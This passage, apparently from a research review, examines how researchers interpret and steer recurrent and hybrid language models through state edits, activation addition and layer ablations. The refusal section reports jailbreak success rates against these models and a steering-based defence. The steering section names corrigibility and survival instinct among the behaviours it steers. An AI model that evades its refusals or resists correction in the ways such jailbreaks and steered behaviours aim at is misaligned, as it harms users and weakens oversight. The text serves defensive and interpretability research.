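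$$2\times0.72\times0.5\times1.5=1.08 .$$

The token becomes about 2.9 times as likely relative to any token whose score did not change. The approximation is inaccurate if a later token writes under the same key. If the second token's key equals $\kappa_i$ (with length one) and $\beta=0.5$, the layer also erases half of the addition, so the score actually rises by only 0.54.

The formula also ignores the normalisation and output gate inside the block, as well as all later layers. Young reports that it still explains 98 per cent of the variance in measured effects ($R^2=0.98$), and describes it in the main text as having no fitted parameters. According to the appendix, however, $G$ is fitted by least squares for each combination of prompt, entry and output token to absorb whatever the rest of the model does, so it is not just the product of forget gates. The high $R^2$ is therefore little evidence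 of how well the formula predicts an effect in advance.

In a second test, Young wrote directions chosen by the formula into the state at one position and measured the target token's score. The change in score had the predicted sign in 84.6 per cent of 2,000 trials, but the correlation between predicted and measured size was only 0.16, and $R^2$ was $-0.06$, slightly worse than always guessing the average. The formula is useful for choosing the direction of an edit but predicts the size of its effect poorly.

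### Replacing one write

Young trained dictionaries of 2,048 entries on states from 5,000 web texts. At a given token, the replacement test takes the entry with the largest coefficient and changes the state as follows:

$$S_t\;\to\;S_t-\beta_tk_tv_t^\top+a_i\,\kappa_i\nu_i^\top .$$

The forward pass then continues, and the score is the KL divergence between the new and original final predictions. Young compared this with deleting the write and with inserting a random entry at the same coefficient. In all three cases, what the delta rule erased under $k_t$ stays erased, so the test measures only the effect of the new content.

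The entry did better than deletion at 92.4 per cent of 4,851 positions. The table shows the median KL divergence for one head in each of three layers.

| Layer | Entry inserted | Write deleted | Random entry inserted | Positions where the entry beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

The choice of head does not seem to explain the result, since inserting the entry did better than deletion 89.3 per cent of the time on average across 15 of layer 9's 16 heads. The dictionary was never active on the remaining head. The random entries did worse than deletion, so the direction of the inserted entry matters.

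However, doing better than deletion is a weak test. In layers 1 and 17, the median divergence with the entry inserted was more than two thirds of that caused by deletion. In layer 9, inserting a typical entry still changed the model's top prediction at 40 to 42 per cent of positions, compared with 63 to 70 per cent for deletion. The size of the effects is also unclear, because Young separately gives median divergences of 0.0004 to 0.0007 for one class of entries, hundreds of times smaller than the 0.40 in the table, and does not explain the difference.

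The test also does not show that rank-1 training is necessary. As a baseline, Young trained an ordinary SAE on the flattened state and kept only the strongest outer product in its reconstruction. On layer 9 of Qwen3.5-0.8B, this baseline beat deletion 91.4 per cent of the time, compared with 91.3 per cent for WriteSAE. In an early test on Mamba-2, WriteSAE did better than the baseline, at 82.9 per cent against 76.3.

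Individual entries are not stable either. When Young retrained the dictionary from a different random seed, fewer than 1 per cent of entries had a close counterpart (cosine similarity above 0.9) in the new one. Entry 1335 in one run responded to punctuation next to list numbers, but another run may have no such entry. Young calls entries that resemble the model's own writes registers and the other active entries bundles, and this split did recur across runs. Layer 9 had 222 registers, 94 bundles and 1,732 inactive entries. The practical value of the split is doubtful, because registers beat deletion 91.4 per cent of the time and bundles 89.0 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

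### Where the replacement test fails

Young ran the same test on other models, and in three of them the entries were no better than deletion. The third column gives the typical cosine similarity between a register and the closest of the model's own writes.

| Model | Recurrence | Similarity to the model's writes | Positions where the entry beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Gated DeltaNet | 0.262 | 92.4% |
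| Qwen3.5-4B | Gated DeltaNet | 0.152 | 48% |
| Mamba-2-370M | Mamba-2 | 0.058 | 88.1% |
| RWKV-7-1.5B | RWKV-7 | 0.180 | 45.3% |
| DeltaNet-1.3B | DeltaNet | 0.997 | 48.3% |

Of the failures, the one on Qwen3.5-4B matters most to anyone who wants to use the method on larger hybrids. Reconstruction error was lower there than in the 0.8-billion-parameter model, so poor reconstruction does not explain the failure. Young concludes that reconstructing the state and matching individual writes become different goals at this scale, and suggests training directly on the writes. Young tested only one head, however, so other heads in the 4-billion-parameter model might do better. Young also trained a dictionary on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 but reports no replacement test for it.

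DeltaNet's registers, of which there were only six, match the model's writes almost perfectly but are useless as replacements. Young's explanation is that DeltaNet has no forget gate, so its state reflects a long history, and the registers match the average direction of many writes instead of the write at a particular token.

### Does the rank of the write explain the differences?

Young argues that the rank of a model's write determines how closely the entries resemble it. Young describes DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet as writing rank-1 outer products, RWKV-7 as making a rank-2 update, and Mamba-2 and gated linear attention (GLA, another recurrent design) as updating a diagonal state. The similarity is lower in Mamba-2 (0.058) and GLA (0.110).

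The classification is wrong for Mamba-2 and GLA. Both write an outer product, as Gated DeltaNet does. GLA differs from Mamba-2 only in letting each row of the state decay at its own rate, which makes the decay diagonal but not the write. Young's appendix gives the Mamba-2 state as a 128-by-64 matrix per head and builds random writes for it as outer products. The rank of 2 for RWKV-7 is easier to defend, because that model can erase along one direction and write along another.

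The measurements do not support the argument even if we accept the labels. GLA's similarity (0.110) is higher than Qwen3.5-27B's (0.085), but the argument implies it should be lower. DeltaNet and Qwen3.5-27B both write outer products, yet their similarities differ by a factor of almost 12. The models also differ in size, training data, layer and number of active entries, and Young examined only one head in most of them. Any of these could explain the ordering.

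### Steering by writing to the state

The same formula can be used to choose what to write into the state to make the model produce a target token. $u_{\text{tok}}^\top W_O\,\nu$ is largest when $\nu$ points along $W_O^\top u_{\text{tok}}$, so Young used that direction. In layer 9 of Qwen3.5-0.8B, Young wrote it at three consecutive positions, each time at three times the size of the model's own write, and let the model generate 20 tokens. The edit counted as a success if the target token appeared at least once.

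For targets that the model initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, success rose from 33.3 to 100 per cent of 300 trials. The edit had no success with three other groups of targets, most of which started below 10,000th place. Over all four groups, the success rate rose from 8.3 to 25.0 per cent. Halving or doubling the strength of the edit reduced success with the first group to 66.7 per cent.

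The perfect score comes from a small set of cases, with 30 prompts, five positions and eight targets, which gives two targets per prompt in each group. Young does not report a comparison with random directions of the same size, or whether the text stayed coherent, so it is hard to say how much of the success depends on the formula.

Removing an entry had a smaller effect. At 150 positions where entry 412 was active, deleting the write made "space", the token it promotes most, about 11 per cent less likely. That token typically ranked about 68,000th, so the model would not have chosen it anyway. Adding the entry at positions where it was not normally active had no significant effect.

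Young also tried to change the style of text from Qwen3.5-4B. Amplifying the layer-9 entries that are most active at sentence boundaries reduced the number of line breaks per 400 tokens from 16.8 to 11.2. Amplifying random entries raised it to 19.0, but Young tested those only at twice the strength. Young chose the reported strength after trying four, and the result remained significant after correcting for this. It is not obvious why amplifying boundary entries should reduce line breaks instead of adding them. Young similarly tried to increase the number of capitalised words using layer-12 entries associated with names, but this had no effect. In 3,600 trials on Mamba-2, editing the state did not make target tokens more frequent, even though the replacement test had worked on that model.

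## Can recurrent models be steered?

Adding a vector to the residual stream steers Mamba and RWKV much as it steers transformers, although some behaviours hardly respond. Researchers can also add a vector to the recurrent state, but the forget gates shrink a single addition with every later token. Several recent methods intervene on the state or on activations to improve task scores rather than to change a chosen behaviour.

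### Contrastive activation addition

Contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Rimsky and colleagues introduced for transformers in 2023, computes a steering vector from pairs of prompts. Paulo and colleagues used the same multiple-choice questions on recurrent models. One question is whether the model consents to being changed so that it uses more slang. Both prompts in the pair contain this question, but one ends with the letter for "yes" and the other with the letter for "no", so subtracting one activation from the other removes much of what is unrelated to the behaviour.

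Let $z$ mean that the answer shows the behaviour, and let $h_\ell$ be the residual vector at the answer letter in layer $\ell$. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages, and the experimenter adds a multiple of it while the model runs:

$$u_\ell=\mathbb{E}[h_\ell\mid z]-\mathbb{E}[h_\ell\mid \neg z],\qquad h_\ell\to h_\ell+m\,u_\ell .$$

The multiplier $m$ is usually between −3 and 3, and a negative value discourages the behaviour. State steering, which Paulo and colleagues introduced, does the same with the recurrent state:

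$$U_\ell=\mathbb{E}[S_\ell\mid z]-\mathbb{E}[S_\ell\mid \neg z],\qquad S_\ell\to S_\ell+m\,U_\ell .$$

### How long does a change to the state last?

Suppose the state is a single number and the forget gate equals 0.9 at every token. If an experimenter adds 1 to the state once, the addition shrinks by a tenth at each later token. By contrast, experimenters usually add a vector to the residual stream at every generated token, so the recurrent layers above receive an altered input each time. If this raises every write by 1, the changes build up in the state.

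| Tokens after the first edit | Change left by one addition to the state | Change when every write rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 6.9 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 9.95 |

The example keeps the gates fixed. In a real model, adding a vector to the residual stream also changes the inputs that later layers use to compute their gates, so it may change how quickly those layers forget. Adding a vector to one layer's state doesn't affect that layer's own gates until the model generates a different token.

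### Steering Mamba and RWKV

Paulo and colleagues tested seven behaviours: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility (accepting correction), hallucination, preference for immediate reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. They compared two models they had fine-tuned for chat, Mamba 2.8b and BTLM-3b (the transformer from their probing experiments). They also compared RWKV-5, a 7-billion-parameter model with a matrix state, with Llama-2-7b-chat.

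Steering worked best in the middle layers of all four models. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was about 0.15 in Mamba, for survival instinct, and about 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination. Sycophancy and refusal changed little or not at all. RWKV-5 also responded less than Llama 2 for some behaviours, again including sycophancy and refusal. But its responses were more regular than Llama 2's, which did not always rise with the multiplier.

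These comparisons are rough. For each multiplier, Paulo and colleagues reported the layer with the largest effect, which makes every model look more steerable than it would at a layer chosen in advance. They also did not normalize the steering vectors, so a multiplier of 2 may be a stronger intervention in one model than in another. Llama 2 differs from RWKV-5 in its training data as well as its architecture.

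State steering also changed the answers of both recurrent models. Combining it with activation steering had a slightly larger effect than either alone, but less than the sum of the two. For survival instinct in Mamba, though, adding state steering slightly reduced the response. Paulo and colleagues suggest that activation steering already changes the state, as in the right-hand column of the table above, so steering the state further in the same direction adds little. The multiple-choice test requires only a single-letter answer, so it provides little evidence of how long the effect of state steering lasts.

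Paulo and colleagues also tried state steering on longer texts. They subtracted the state after "Write in English" from the state after "Use French", and added half the difference to RWKV-5's state just before it answered "Tell me a story about dogs". The model wrote a story in French. Other vectors produced a story about sullen, unfriendly dogs or one in the style of a text message. When they used a multiplier of 2 for the text-message vector, the whole story was "U ok?". They give only example stories and do not report how often such edits succeed. The model could also keep writing in French after the addition has decayed, because it reads its own French words.

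Hybrids provide firmer evidence that the state influences the choice of language. In the cache-swapping experiments described earlier, the answer's language followed the recurrent states. In a related test, Afendulev and colleagues let Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B read an instruction such as "Answer only in French", then deleted either the attention cache or the recurrent states before asking a question. With only the recurrent states left, the models answered in the right language 70 to 79 per cent of the time. With only the attention cache left, they did so about 1 per cent of the time, although they could still name the language if asked. Some of the failures may have occurred because deleting one kind of memory creates a condition that did not occur in training. Still, the result suggests that language and style are sensible targets for state steering in these hybrids.

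### Refusal

Steering barely changed refusal in the experiments by Paulo and colleagues, but *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) found a direction that strongly affects it in another Mamba model. Bosco and Srinivasan studied Falcon-Mamba-7B, RWKV-6, the hybrid Zamba2-7B and several transformers. They computed the direction as the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. If a separate linear probe classified a prompt as harmful, they added the direction throughout the answer.

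They measured how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) still produced unsafe answers. The figures below are for one common type of jailbreak.

| Model | Where they steered | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | Mamba block output | 98.0% | 5.0% |
| Mistral-7B (transformer) | Attention output | 98.0% | 14.0% |
| RWKV-6 | Time-mixing output | 47.5% | 27.5% |
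| Zamba2-7B (hybrid) | Mamba output | 31.7% | 5.0% |
| Zamba2-7B (hybrid) | Attention output | 31.7% | 0.0% |

The effect was weakest on RWKV-6, which was tested on only 40 prompts. On Falcon-Mamba, the method worked less well against role-play prompts, which still succeeded 30 per cent of the time.

Where the direction was estimated mattered more than where it was added. In a control on Falcon-Mamba, a direction estimated from the block's output left 6 per cent of answers unsafe, whether it was added there or to the residual stream. When the direction was instead estimated in the residual stream and applied at the same strength, the model produced broken, repetitive text, and the automated judge scored every answer as unsafe. The same contrast appeared in Mistral, so it is not specific to recurrent models. The residual-stream direction could also work within a narrow range of lower strengths.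 The difference may therefore lie partly in how strongly each direction can be applied before the text becomes incoherent.

This might help explain why Paulo and colleagues, who estimated their vectors in the residual stream, had little success steering refusal. But they also used smaller multipliers, a different Mamba model and multiple-choice questions, any of which could be the cause.

As a defence, the method performed about as well as a simple rule that returns a fixed refusal whenever the same probe detects harm, so there is little reason to prefer it. Without the probe, steering made Falcon-Mamba refuse 86 per cent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 12 per cent normally. The steering direction thus makes the model refuse in general, and the probe distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. In Zamba2's Mamba layers, the probe failed to make this distinction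 when harmless requests were written in the format of a jailbreak.

Bosco and Srinivasan also tested whether refusal depended on the direction by removing it. They rotated Llama's refusal direction into the coordinates of each recurrent or hybrid model, and the models refused less often once it was removed. Removing a random direction had almost no effect in Falcon-Mamba but also reduced refusals substantially in RWKV-6, so the evidence that RWKV-6 shares a refusal direction with Llama is weaker.

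Their results add another case in which a signal can be decoded from a model but does not control its behaviour. A probe detected harmful prompts from Falcon-Mamba's step size $\Delta_t$ almost as well as from the block's output, but holding $\Delta_t$ constant did not change the model's refusals.

Steering can also fail for reasons unrelated to architecture. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), CAA could not make the hybrid Falcon-H1-Tiny-90M point out conflicting information or decline to answer, and it failed in the same way on the transformer Llama-3.2-3B. The paper attributes both failures to a lack of instruction tuning.

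### Learned initial states and state offsets

Researchers can learn the addition to the state by gradient descent on task examples, rather than by averaging states, while leaving the model's weights unchanged. This is a form of fine-tuning, and researchers judge it by task scores. The learned addition has the same problem of decay.

Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *State-offset Tuning*, explain the problem by way of prefix tuning, a method that trains artificial tokens placed before the text. In a transformer, every later token can attend to them directly. In a basic SSM, they can act only through the state that they leave behind. With a constant decay $\bar A$, the state becomes

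$$\hat h_t = h_t+\bar A^{\,t}\,h_{\text{prefix}} ,$$

so training the artificial tokens can achieve no more than choosing the initial state directly. In Mamba, a learned initial state $h'$ changes the output at token $t$ to

$$\hat y_t=y_t+C_t\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{t}\bar A_i\Big)h' ,$$

and the product of decays shrinks as the text gets longer. State-offset tuning drops the product:

$$\hat y_t=y_t+C_t\,h' .$$

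The layer adds the same $h'$ to what it reads at each token but does not carry the addition forward in the state. In the earlier numerical example, an offset of 1 would stay at 1 instead of fading to 0.005 or building up towards 10.

Kang and colleagues compared these methods on Mamba-1, along with LoRA, a widely used method that trains small low-rank changes to the weights. They applied LoRA only to the SSM part of the block. Spider tests whether a model can turn questions into database queries, and GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks.

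| Method | Spider | GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning | 39.7 | 68.6 |
| Learned initial state | 51.8 | 77.4 |
| State offset | 57.4 | 78.5 |
| LoRA | 56.3 | 78.3 |

The offset beat the learned initial state on both datasets, as expected from the argument about decay. It beat LoRA only narrowly, and on a third dataset LoRA did better on one of the two measures.

Learned initial states did much better in hybrids. Young (2026), in *S0 Tuning*, trained one for each recurrent layer of Qwen3.5-4B, using about 48 correct solutions to programming problems. On 84 other problems from the same benchmark, the share solved at the first attempt rose from 48.8 to 72.2 per cent, while LoRA reached 61.5. In a direct comparison, a version that added a learned offset at every token gained 27.1 percentage points, against 23.5 for the initial state. The initial state improved mathematics scores by only 3 to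 5 points and did not help with database queries.

Young attributes the contrast with Mamba-1 to the larger matrix states in these hybrids. But the comparison with LoRA was uneven, because on Qwen3.5 LoRA could change only the eight attention layers. On Falcon-H1-7B, where LoRA could also change the recurrent layers, the two methods tied at about 71 to 72 per cent. The best strength for the initial state also differed almost tenfold between the two models, so experimenters cannot simply reuse a setting from one recurrence in another.

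It is unclear how the initial state has such a large effect. By the end of the prompt, its direct influence on the model's predictions had fallen to 0.03 per cent on Young's measure. Yet in 23 of 27 newly solved problems, the answer differed from the original at the first character. Young attributes this to a slight remaining bias, just large enough to change the first choice, which then alters the rest of the answer. Since the model predicts the first character from the last token of the prompt, this explanation requires the leading options to have been nearly tied in most of these problems. The learned state might also mainly change how the model formats the start of its answer, which would raise the score without making the model better at programming.

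### Activation subspace bottlenecks

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, use the word steering for an intervention with no target behaviour at all. They multiply selected activations by a constant, in the hope of relieving a bottleneck that holds the model back. They developed the procedure on the 24-layer Mamba-130m:

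1. They broke the model's parameters into sparsely used parts and looked for a layer where the entropy of these parts' contributions jumps. This pointed to layer 20.
2. Within that layer, they selected the 668 of 768 "subspaces" whose activations varied most across texts. They call these Delta-sensitive, after the step size $\Delta_t$.
3. They set each one to zero in turn and measured the fall in next-token accuracy.
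4. They multiplied the 435 subspaces with the largest falls by 5, and another 155 that made little difference by 2. They chose these factors by trying values from 0.1 to 100 on text from the Pile.

Mohan and colleagues report an average improvement of 8.27 per cent across seven SSMs and six benchmarks, which cover question answering, reasoning, instruction following and long texts. They tuned the procedure once per model rather than for each task.

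These results call for caution. The procedure amplifies 590 of the 768 subspaces, or 77 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with a narrow bottleneck. The seven models listed include the already steered Mamba and a redesigned version of it, so they are not independent tests. The results for Mamba-130m also conflict. The text reports its largest gain, 17.5 per cent, on instruction following, but a separate comparison shows 72.5 per cent accuracy on that benchmark both with and without steering. That comparison suggests the choice of layer matters, since the same intervention in neighbouring layers lowered accuracy to between 59 and 69 per cent.

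As a further check, Mohan and colleagues redesigned the architecture to avoid the bottleneck and trained the result, Stable-Mamba, from scratch. At 130 million parameters, it averaged 81.7 per cent on RULER, a set of long-context tasks, compared with 72.6 for the original Mamba and 78.3 for the steered one. The inputs were only 1,000 tokens long. Stable-Mamba combines seven changes, including several timescales for the state, sparse attention and new gates. They did not test the changes separately, so the improvement could come from the added attention or another change rather than from removing the bottleneck in layer 20.

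## Which layers do what in a hybrid model?

In the hybrids that researchers have tested, attention layers do nearly all the exact retrieval of earlier text, but in some of them the recurrent layers determine what the attention layers search for. Researchers disagree about how strictly the two kinds of layer divide the work, partly because many experiments only remove one kind and measure which abilities get worse.

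### Two routes between tokens

In a hybrid, information can travel between tokens through attention, through the recurrent state, or through one and then the other. The table shows how removing one route would affect three hypothetical models while they retrieve a fact from the prompt.

| How the model retrieves the fact | Attention removed | Recurrence removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention does everything | Fails | Works |
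| Either route can do it alone | Works | Works |
| Recurrent layers build the query and attention looks it up | Fails | Fails |

Removing attention cannot distinguish the first model from the third, even though the recurrent layers contribute nothing in one and are essential in the other. Removing the recurrent layers would distinguish them only if the rest of the model kept working. It often doesn't, because later layers receive inputs unlike those in training, so the model may fail at retrieval simply because it no longer works as a language model. Replacing an internal value with one from another prompt does less damage, because every layer stays in place.

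### Retrieval without attention

In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) tested RecurrentGemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Jamba-Mini-1.6, which has 51 billion parameters but uses 12 billion per token. They hid a sentence about San Francisco in up to 4,096 tokens of essays and asked each model to find it. They gradually weakened attention by keeping the heads that concentrated their attention on the fewest tokens and setting the outputs of the others to zero.

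With no attention heads, all three models scored zero on retrieval. Repeating the text and the question, a technique meant to help recurrent models, did not restore it. Without attention, Jamba also lost about 7 points on GLUE and about 42 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. With 5 of the 32 heads in each attention layer, it lost only 6 points on MMLU. The paper describes retrieval with 5 heads as nearly perfect, but also reports that accuracy starts to decline below 27 heads and collapses at about 6, so the minimum number needed for retrieval is uncertain.

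Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on attention and that the SSM layers contribute nothing. The first claim has better support than the second, because they never removed or altered the recurrent layers. One of their results is compatible with a recurrent contribution. RecurrentGemma-2B scored 68.8 per cent when they switched off attention while it read the prompt and restored it for the answer, compared with 50.3 per cent normally. During reading, only the recurrent layers could move information between tokens, so any context in the cached keys and values must have come from them. However, retrieval may have required little context in the keys.

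Afendulev and colleagues found a similar division when they measured exact retrieval in Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 with their deletion test. The models kept 64 to 98 per cent of their normal accuracy with only the attention cache, but scored zero with only the recurrent states. The states still held a vague record of the text, since the models accepted words that had not appeared but resembled listed words in meaning or spelling.

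"Exclusively" is too strong for some other hybrids. Kale and colleagues patched seven models, and in four of them recurrent layers could look up a location, though this seldom changed the answer. RecurrentGemma-9B was not one of the four, and two of Michalak and Abreu's three models belong to the RecurrentGemma family.

### Gather-and-aggregate heads

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) traces attention's advantage to a few heads that work in two steps. In a multiple-choice question, a gather head collects the content of each option at the option's last token, often a line break. At the end of the prompt, an aggregate head in a later layer reads these summaries and gives the most weight to the relevant one.

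Researchers cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first 18 layers and kept only one attention head in each of the last two layers. This model still scored 66 per cent on MMLU. Removing either head lowered the score to about 25 per cent, the level of guessing, but hardly changed the model's scores on tests of knowledge.

Pure SSMs develop the same two steps, but their implicit attention weights are more spread out. In similarly shortened models, Llama kept 98 per cent of its MMLU score with one aggregate head. Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama, needed two heads to keep 95 per cent, and Falcon-Mamba-7B needed four channels to keep 86 per cent.

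Zamba2-7B, a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention, relies on attention for the second step. Bick and colleagues stopped nine attention heads at the final position from attending to earlier tokens and left every Mamba-2 layer intact. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3 to 34.9 per cent, while accuracy on knowledge tasks stayed at about 70 per cent.

Researchers also tried adding attention to a recurrent model. They trained each layer of a Mamba-2 model separately to imitate the corresponding layer of Llama. The assembled model scored 64 per cent on knowledge tasks, close to Llama's 69, but only 33 per cent on MMLU, where Llama scored 67. Replacing layer 17 with Llama's original raised MMLU to 50 per cent, and restoring just one of that layer's attention heads raised it to 44. Restoring most other layers made little difference or lowered the score. These gains are better evidence of what attention contributes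 than a fall in accuracy after removing it, because general damage to the model could explain a fall but not a gain.

In a broader test, Bick and colleagues ranked heads by their importance for looking up values in a small dictionary, then disabled the top 30. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after.

| Model | MMLU | Extracting facts from web pages | Knowledge tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
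| Llama-8B (transformer) | 68.1 → 38.7 | 90.8 → 74.0 | 68.5 → 64.4 |
| Llamba-8B (Mamba-2) | 60.7 → 58.1 | 20.0 → 18.1 | 69.1 → 68.2 |
| Zamba2-7B (hybrid) | 65.1 → 54.0 | 91.7 → 43.7 | 70.6 → 67.3 |

Bick and colleagues interpret Llamba's small losses as a sign that it spreads retrieval over many weak heads. This interpretation fits the MMLU result, but Llamba's accuracy on web pages was already low, so it could not fall much. In Zamba2 they disabled only attention heads, assuming that these do the retrieval, so the table provides no evidence about Zamba2's Mamba-2 heads.

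### How recurrent layers build the query

An aggregate head needs a query to select the right summary. *Who Asks, Who Answers* investigates where this query comes from in Qwen3.5, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and Granite 4.0, which uses Mamba-2. Each prompt contains eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asks for the value of one key. When the researchers cut off Qwen3.5-9B after successive layers, retrieval stayed at chance until they included attention layer 19, which they call the reader.

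They then intervened on blocks of three consecutive Gated DeltaNet layers. To remove a block, they set its recurrent layers' outputs to zero and kept its MLPs. To transplant it, they replaced its output at the final token with the output from a prompt that had the same dictionary but a question about another key.

| Intervention in Qwen3.5-9B | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the first block | Accuracy falls to 1% |
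| Remove the block just before the reader | Accuracy stays at 100%, but the reader's attention to the correct entry falls from 0.83 to 0.06 |
| Transplant that block's output | 99% of answers switch to the other prompt's value |
| Transplant that block's recurrent states | 99% of answers switch |
| Transplant any other block's output | No answers switch |

The transplants show that the block before the reader normally determines which entry the model retrieves. Accuracy after removal doesn't reveal this role, because later attention layers can recover the answer without the block. Smaller models have less of this backup, and removing the equivalent block lowered accuracy to 13 per cent in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to zero in the 1-billion-parameter Granite.

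The block mainly affects the reader's query rather than its keys. The researchers tested this by recomputing the reader's attention with either the query or the keys taken from a run without the block. The correct entry received the most attention on only about half the prompts when they replaced the query, but on all of them when they replaced the keys.

The state transplant suggests that the recurrent state carries the identity of the requested key. The researchers copied the states just before the final token and let the model process that token. Transplanting the block's input at the final token instead had no effect. However, the answer begins "The value of mango is", which repeats the key just before the model must give the value. The state therefore has to hold the key for only a few tokens, and the experiment does not show that it could hold the key over a long text.

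Removing a block can mislead about its role, as the first block shows. Removing it destroyed retrieval, but replacing it with a fixed linear map, applied to each token separately, restored accuracy to 100 per cent. Such a map cannot move information between tokens, so retrieval in this task depends on the block converting each token into a form that later layers can use, not on its recurrent memory.

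The researchers also exchanged blocks between the two model families, using linear maps to convert between their internal coordinates. The small Granite retrieved 92 per cent of values with a block from Qwen3.5-0.8B in place of its own, against 1 per cent with the block missing. A linear map alone, or the Qwen block with its recurrent outputs set to zero, gave at most 28 per cent, so the conversion maps do not explain the result. The reverse exchange gave 95 per cent. Between the larger models, Qwen's block gave 94 per cent in Granite, but Granite's blocks helped little in Qwen, giving 46 per cent, compared with 35 per cent when the block was missing and 75 per cent for the intact model, all measured before later readers could compensate.

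In Qwen3.5-27B, retrieval is spread over more layers. No single block could redirect it, but transplanting five blocks together switched 98 per cent of answers. Removing the same five blocks left accuracy at 100 per cent.

These findings agree with Michalak and Abreu's that attention performs the lookup. They conflict with the claim that recurrent layers contribute nothing, if that claim extends to Qwen3.5 and Granite. Michalak and Abreu's main test could not have detected the recurrent layers' contribution to the query, because a query has no effect once the attention layer that reads it is removed. The two studies share no models, so RecurrentGemma and Jamba may build their queries without help from recurrent layers. Transplanting recurrent states between prompts in those models would test this.

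### Function vectors and in-context learning

Language models can also learn a task from examples in the prompt, such as pairs of countries and capitals. This is called in-context learning. In transformers, the outputs of certain attention heads carry information about the task, and researchers call the average output of such a head a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations can make the model perform the task on a prompt without examples.

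Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, looked for function vectors in models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. For head $j$ in layer $l$, they averaged the output at the last token over prompts $P_t$ with correct examples of task $t$:

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{lj}=\frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p\in P_t}a_{lj}(p).$$

They then took a prompt $\tilde p$ with shuffled examples, replaced the head's output with this average, and measured the change in the model's score $f$ for the correct answer $y$:

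$$\text{effect}=f(\tilde p\mid a_{lj}:=\bar a^{\,t}_{lj})[y]-f(\tilde p)[y].$$

They ranked heads by their average effect, then added the function vectors of the top 2 to 20 per cent to prompts without examples. The table shows the results on tasks that require knowledge stored in the model, such as naming a country's currency.

| Model | Effect of adding function vectors |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B (transformers) | Clear improvement |
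| Mamba-1.4B | Clear improvement |
| Mamba-2-1.3B | Little improvement |
| Hymba-1.5B (attention and Mamba side by side) | Clear improvement from attention heads, little from Mamba heads |
| Zamba2-1.2B (attention and Mamba-2 in separate layers) | Clear improvement from attention heads, little from Mamba-2 heads |

On tasks that require understanding a passage, such as sentiment classification, function vectors gave smaller and less consistent gains. Adding the ones from the two hybrids' recurrent heads lowered performance.

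When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of Mamba-2's top heads with an average over all tasks, its performance fell about as much as the other models' did. Those heads therefore matter, but adding their average outputs does not convey the task well. The researchers hypothesize that each Mamba-2 head is too small to hold enough information about the task.

This explanation depends on how they count heads. They treat an entire Mamba-1 layer as one head, so a function vector there includes the whole layer's output. By Dao and Gu's count, Mamba-1's heads are smaller than Mamba-2's. Part of the difference may therefore come from comparing whole layers with parts of layers. A fairer test would combine all the heads in each Mamba-2 layer. Wang and colleagues steered whole layers and found that Mamba-1's middle layers had a strong effect, but they don't name any such layers in Mamba-2.

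### Removing every layer of one kind

In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed all the layers of one kind from Qwen3.5-0.8B and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. One of their results seems to show that recurrent layers matter far more than attention.

| Layers removed | Perplexity | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
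| None | 7.6 | – |
| 6 attention layers | 625 | 4.4 |
| 18 Gated DeltaNet layers | 268,337 | 10.5 |
| 6 random layers (average of five trials) | 41,154 | – |
| 18 random layers (average of five trials) | 1,748,920 | – |

The comparison is uneven because the experimenters removed three times as many recurrent layers as attention layers. They also skipped each layer entirely, including its MLP. Perplexity exaggerates the gap because it is the exponential of the loss. Measured by loss, removing the recurrent layers did about 2.4 times as much damage as removing the attention layers, so it did less damage per layer. The per-layer figure is only a rough guide, since the effects of removing layers do not simply add up. With a perplexity of 268,337, the remaining network no longer works as a language model.

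The random controls show how much can depend on a single layer. One of the five trials with six random layers removed layer 0, a Gated DeltaNet layer, and had a perplexity of 204,370. The other four averaged 350, below the 625 for removing attention. Borobia and colleagues suggest that removing one kind of layer can do less harm than removing random layers, but for attention that conclusion depends on this one trial.

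Their results for Falcon-H1-0.5B are more informative. This model runs attention and Mamba-2 side by side in each of its 36 blocks, so they could remove either one from every block while leaving the MLPs in place. Perplexity rose from 5.6 to 295 without Mamba-2 and to 17.7 without attention. This is reasonable evidence that the trained model depends more on Mamba-2 for predicting ordinary text. It does not show what the Mamba-2 layers compute, or how well a model trained without them would perform. It is also weak evidence about retrieval, because predicting ordinary text rarely requires it. Removing either component lowered Falcon-H1's MMLU score to about 22 per cent, slightly below chance.

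Removing attention layer 15 from Qwen3.5-0.8B lowered average accuracy on MMLU and a set of science questions more than removing any other single layer. Removing Gated DeltaNet layer 0 had the second-largest effect. *Who Asks, Who Answers* independently identifies layer 15 as the first reader in the same model, and reports that removing layer 0 alone reduced the model's retrieval accuracy to zero.

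## How are a recurrent model's internal values recorded and changed?

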